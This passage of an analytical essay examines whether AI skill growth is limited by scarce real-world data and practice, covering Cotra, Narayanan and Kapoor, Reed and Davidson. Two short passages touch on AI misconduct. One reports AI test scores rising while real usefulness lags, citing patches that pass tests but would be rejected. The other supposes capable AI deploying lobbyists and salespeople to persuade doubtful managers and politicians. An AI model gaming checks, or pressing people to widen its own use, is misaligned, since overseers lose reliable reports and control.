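3. Neither simulators nor skills learned elsewhere can replace it.

If all three hold, AI can't master these skills much faster than people let it practise them. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that before a new capability affects the economy, companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. They restate this claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). It could be true even if AI learned everything inside a data centre, so evidence of slow adoption isn't evidence of slow learning.

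### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten and often keep the rest secret. Software tested without that knowledge can fail badly. Second Thoughts quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

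Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes a more basic problem in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that for most tasks, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. For example, he says Anthropic's Claude writes fluently about strategy for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because it learned to produce advice that looks good, and nothing in that training rewarded winning.

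Computer code is different because the text is itself the finished work. To show how much this helped, Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours of work to make the same progress in AI programming. He thinks most other jobs are still in that position.

He concludes that more efficient learning won't help where there is no data to learn from. That is true, but few jobs leave no records at all. A law firm has contracts, emails and court results, even if nobody wrote down why a partner chose one argument over another. For most jobs, then, the first premise supports only the weaker conclusion that useful data are scarce and expensive.

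AI companies are already paying for such data. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Some of that money buys reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with built-in scores. According to Reed, the supplier Mechanize describes each environment as a week's work for one engineer, who fixes one failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, 200 engineers would need about a year to build 10,000 environments.

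Engineers can build these environments in parallel, so money speeds up the work until there are no more experts to hire. Peter McIntyre, who runs another supplier, Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that building tasks to train models to resist malicious instructions takes experts in attacking AI systems, and that the number of good ones is limited. He said going too fast would "just produce slop".

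Reed takes this piecemeal work as a sign that AI gets good only at what it practises. A reader of his essay replied that general ability may arrive suddenly. Some small networks do memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly start solving new ones (known as grokking). Nobody knows whether anything similar will happen with the skills of a lawyer or a factory manager, so how companies train models today is only moderate evidence about how later ones will learn.

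### Practice that does harm

The second premise combines the wait for data with people's reluctance to be test subjects. In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why AI tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop online. The report tools produce text that a person can check, while the shopping agents spend someone's money.

The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of a task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a booking takes 20 steps, it completes the whole booking correctly about 36% of the time. Cotra thinks one or two missing abilities, such as noticing and correcting errors, may be enough to fix this, and that AI might not need vast amounts of real practice to acquire them. If the agent corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete about 90% of bookings.

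Self-correction helps most where feedback was already quick, because an agent can only fix errors it can see. A wrong date appears in the confirmation email, so a careful agent can fix it within a minute. But if a hotel is miserable for a guest who can't climb stairs, the booking looks fine until the guest arrives.

Narayanan told Cotra that he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell. As of April 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would achieve this.

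Some of the delay also depends on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that learning more about people and societies takes experiments on them, from drug tests to economic policy, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. A government could allow faster expansion. Second Thoughts notes that lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might pull ahead of more cautious ones.

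### Learning in a simulator, working in the world

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Cotra suggests that after 10 million practice runs in video games, an AI might need only 10,000 long real-world examples, rather than 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. If each example were a week of someone's work, 1,000 people would need about 190 years to produce 10 million and ten weeks to produce 10,000. Her numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

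Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this sort would count against the speed limit. Cotra and Narayanan record that the most convincing evidence for him would be any real-world skill that developers had built purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. His view would also shift a great deal if a general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box within a year or two, or if it were proven that AI companies were letting their own AI systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and handle large sums of money.

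Driving provides the nearest thing to such evidence. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes software that learned to drive entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The software drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, more than three and a half times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. Gigaflow produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics chips. Although the software had never trained on human driving, it beat the previous best system on recorded scenes of real traffic.

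This is a striking result, but the tests used recordings rather than real roads. They show that software can learn in a simulator to make good decisions about when to brake or merge, but not that a car running this software could carry passengers safely through glare, rain and roadworks.

Waymo (2026) tests rare events in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to its car. Its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes this year, and some did so again after a fix. Either the simulator lacked those situations, or the software handled them correctly in simulation and badly on the road. Waymo also has a huge amount of road data, so it is hard to say how well its cars would drive if it had relied on simulation alone.

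Walking robots are better evidence for Cotra, since even Goldberg accepts that training in simulation has worked well for them. Some physical skills can evidently be learned this way despite the sim-to-real gap. But walking depends on physics that stays the same from place to place, while much of a lawyer's work depends on what a particular client wants.

The evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but staff said AI helped mainly as an assistant, a lesser role than running teams and budgets. A good AI personal assistant would also be ambiguous evidence today, because its developer may have learned from millions of users, as Cursor does, and its success would then support Narayanan's view. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't measure transfer without knowing what a model was trained on, and AI companies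 seldom publish that.

Reed doubts that people's wants can be simulated at all. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that a market produces information as people buy and sell, so some of that information doesn't exist until they trade. A simulator can't reproduce preferences that customers haven't yet formed. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks before each game, but his plans are useless after about five minutes of play.

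The comparison fits launching a product or winning an election. It exaggerates the problem for routine work, because most customers who call about a late parcel want what earlier customers wanted, so old records are a decent guide.

### A better learner

The fullest reply to the speed-limit argument is Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026). He accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take an enormous amount of data. But he argues that once AI can do AI research, it will find a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer, and that companies will then use that method instead of today's to teach AI everything else.

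Critics reply that skills learned on a computer often fail elsewhere. Davidson answers that they are confusing a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Current language models use the Transformer, a design that researchers developed for text but that also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory.

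Companies would also have an advantage over evolution, which never selected human learning for how well it worked outside that setting. They could develop methods on coding and mathematics, test them on unfamiliar computer games, accounting software and government IT systems, and keep only those that worked well everywhere. They could also check the methods on a few real jobs.

Davidson is probably right that good learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. But his examples make transfer look somewhat more common than it is, because people remember AlphaZero and the Transformer, which worked on many problems, and forget methods that worked on only one. AlphaZero also learns Go only because a computer can play millions of games and score each one instantly. The method transfers to new games, but contract negotiation has no similar supply of scored attempts.

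Transformer reports that supporters also compare a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's software, which needed vastly more practice. Humans clearly learn efficiently, but the teenager has also spent about 16 years watching moving objects and guessing what other people will do. The example therefore suggests that real-world experience transfers well, but it is weaker evidence that experience gained in a data centre does too.

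Reed also asks how AI researchers in a data centre would know which of two learning methods was better without a wide range of real problems to try them on. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He expects an isolated AI to keep raising its test scores without becoming much more useful outside the data centre. His main example is METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass automated tests. Davidson's plan only partly answers this, since a method that transfers between ten kinds of software may still fail on a problem that involves no software.

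### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even an efficient learner needs some real examples. Davidson proposes that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would capture about 300 years of work experience.

This would be plenty for a job with quick outcomes. If the 1,000 people each answered 40 customer calls a day for a company, they would record 3.4 million calls over 85 working days, and the company would usually know within days whether a caller's problem had come back. A human agent working at that pace would take less than a tenth as many calls in a 30-year career.

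The picture changes when a job's results take longer to arrive. If each person does one project after another, each project lasts L months, and the recording lasts four months, the number of projects recorded from start to finish is about

1,000 × (4/L − 1),

as long as L is less than four. When L is four or more, there are none.

| Time from start to result | Complete projects recorded |
|---|---|
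| 1 week | About 16,000 |
| 1 month | 3,000 |
| 3 months | About 330 |
| 4 months or more | None |

Recording 100,000 people would multiply the first three rows by 100 and leave the last one unchanged. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* raises a similar problem for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI that codes better than any human appears in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Such a coder would have to reason reliably over projects lasting months, and the essay argues that the data needed to teach this may not be available.

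If 1,000 people each lead a ten-year drug project, and the projects are at evenly spread stages, about 33 will finish during the four months. The cameras will have recorded the last few meetings of those projects but not the choice of target, which probably affected the result more than anything else.

Davidson could reasonably reply that people also learn this job from very few results, since a person might lead only three or four such projects in a career. They rely on colleagues, textbooks and the history of other projects, and an AI could learn from all of these too. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could plausibly use the recordings and the company's old files to match an average project leader.

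Beating that leader would be harder. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail under human leadership, and finding out whether an AI's unusual choices were better would require waiting for the trials. Replacing the leader also doesn't shorten the year that a patient spends taking the drug. So AI could automate a slow job fairly quickly and still leave the work slow, and a forecast of when AI will do most jobs shouldn't serve as a forecast of when it will cure most diseases.

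Collecting the recordings could also take several rounds. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such frictions would lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Davidson's four months covers one round. If the first recordings did not show why an engineer had rejected a wafer, TSMC would have to change what it recorded and start again. Four six-month rounds would take two years.

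Companies may refuse to take part, since their private data often keep them ahead of competitors. Davidson replies that AI companies could pay very high prices, or train an AI that only the company supplying the data could use. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of a software intelligence explosion, because firms that refused would lose to those that took part. This is plausible for software firms and call centres, but companies with few competitors, such as advanced chipmakers, could refuse for much longer.

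### Whether the delays shrink as AI improves

Davidson also expects data problems to slow the software intelligence explosion itself, though he would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

One cause is the quality of training data. Companies now improve their data mainly by using what skilled people know. Once AI is better than those people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of thinking and computing. Davidson calls the other cause a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, so a model that still learns inefficiently may be worse at research with the new method than with the old one.

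He argues that these handicaps would slow every stage by about the same proportion, perhaps making each step 50% longer. The delays would then depend on the length of each step rather than being fixed, so they would postpone the acceleration without ending it.

That seems reasonable for work that AI does itself, because a faster AI writes the missing tutorials faster. But much of the work would be computation on a limited stock of chips, and the delay would shrink only if software efficiency grew faster than the number of examples each new method needs. No one has data on this, because no AI has yet had to teach itself a field that people don't understand.

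Waits for people and physical processes don't shrink in the same way. One four-month recording project after the explosion adds four months to the total. If AI needed new recordings at each of ten steps, they would add 40 months, and no step could take less than four months. Davidson's timetable therefore depends on the loop rarely having to wait for anything outside the data centre.

AI research meets that condition better than most fields. As Forethought notes, an AI company can watch its systems do the actual job, see what goes wrong and build exercises to correct it, all in-house. But Davidson concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI learns to do AI research. He also concedes that if some new methods work only when training runs keep growing, the lack of extra chips "could very plausibly block" the explosion, a limit he attributes to computing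 power rather than data.

### Whether AI could deploy itself

Some people who accept that AI needs real experience still expect it to get that experience quickly, because capable AI would in effect deploy itself. On this view, many of today's obstacles persist only because skilled human labour is scarce. An AI as good as the best people could design the few experiments that would teach it most, plan how a company should use it, and learn a job by shadowing staff as a new employee does. Other copies could then use what one copy had learned. The AI could also supply free consultants for a month's trial, and salespeople and lobbyists to persuade doubtful managers and politicians.

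Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that better AI can avoid slow feedback. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone can see the problems this causes, so greater intelligence isn't needed to identify them.

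AI as Normal Technology also warns against confusing access with use. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. But the paper also reports that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That result better supports the other side, since a software change removed an obstacle that had lasted for most of a year.

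More capable AI could probably remove many obstacles of this sort, such as clumsy products, bad instructions and slow paperwork. It would have less effect where people want the delay. If a regulator requires a year of safety data, better advice won't produce the data sooner. Lobbying might persuade the regulator to accept six months of data, but that would put patients at more risk, and side effects that take longer to appear would be discovered only after the public was exposed to them.

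### What each side predicts

Both views predict fast progress in coding, so that progress isn't evidence for one over the other. They disagree about what happens in other fields once AI has become very good at AI research.

| Question | If real use sets the pace | If a better learner avoids the wait |
|---|---|---|
| How do new skills arrive? | One field at a time, after AI has worked in it | In many fields soon after AI takes over AI research |
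| How much real data does a new field need? | A great deal, even for the best models | About as much as a person needs, or less |
| Where do AI companies put their effort? | Customers, data deals and businesses of their own | AI research, with just enough products to pay for it |
| What do rising test scores mean? | Real performance often lags behind | Real performance follows fairly closely |
| When does AI do most work in competitive industries? | Years later for Reed, decades for Narayanan and Kapoor | Within about a year of a software intelligence explosion |

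The third row is the easiest to observe, but companies' behaviour depends on their beliefs and their need for money as well as on the facts about learning. Reed expects AI companies to take over industries one by one, because owning a business is a sure way to get its data. Cotra worries that they will instead neglect products such as personal assistants that would become much easier to build after an explosion in AI research. In that case the public would see few intermediate versions and have little warning.

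Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through use. But he and Cotra want AI companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in AI as Normal Technology that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it builds ever better versions of itself.

The second row would provide the most direct test. Narayanan suggests checking whether a model can use a phrasebook alone to become fluent in a language it has never seen. Cotra and Narayanan discuss an existing experiment of this kind, which Cotra found unsatisfying because the model didn't become truly fluent. An AI company could run a similar test on jobs by recording how many real examples each new model needs to learn work that its training left out. If that number fell from millions to thousands over a few generations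 of models, it would be strong evidence against the third premise. Cotra has looked for a reproducible measure of this and found none, mainly because it is hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know what it is supposed to be learning.
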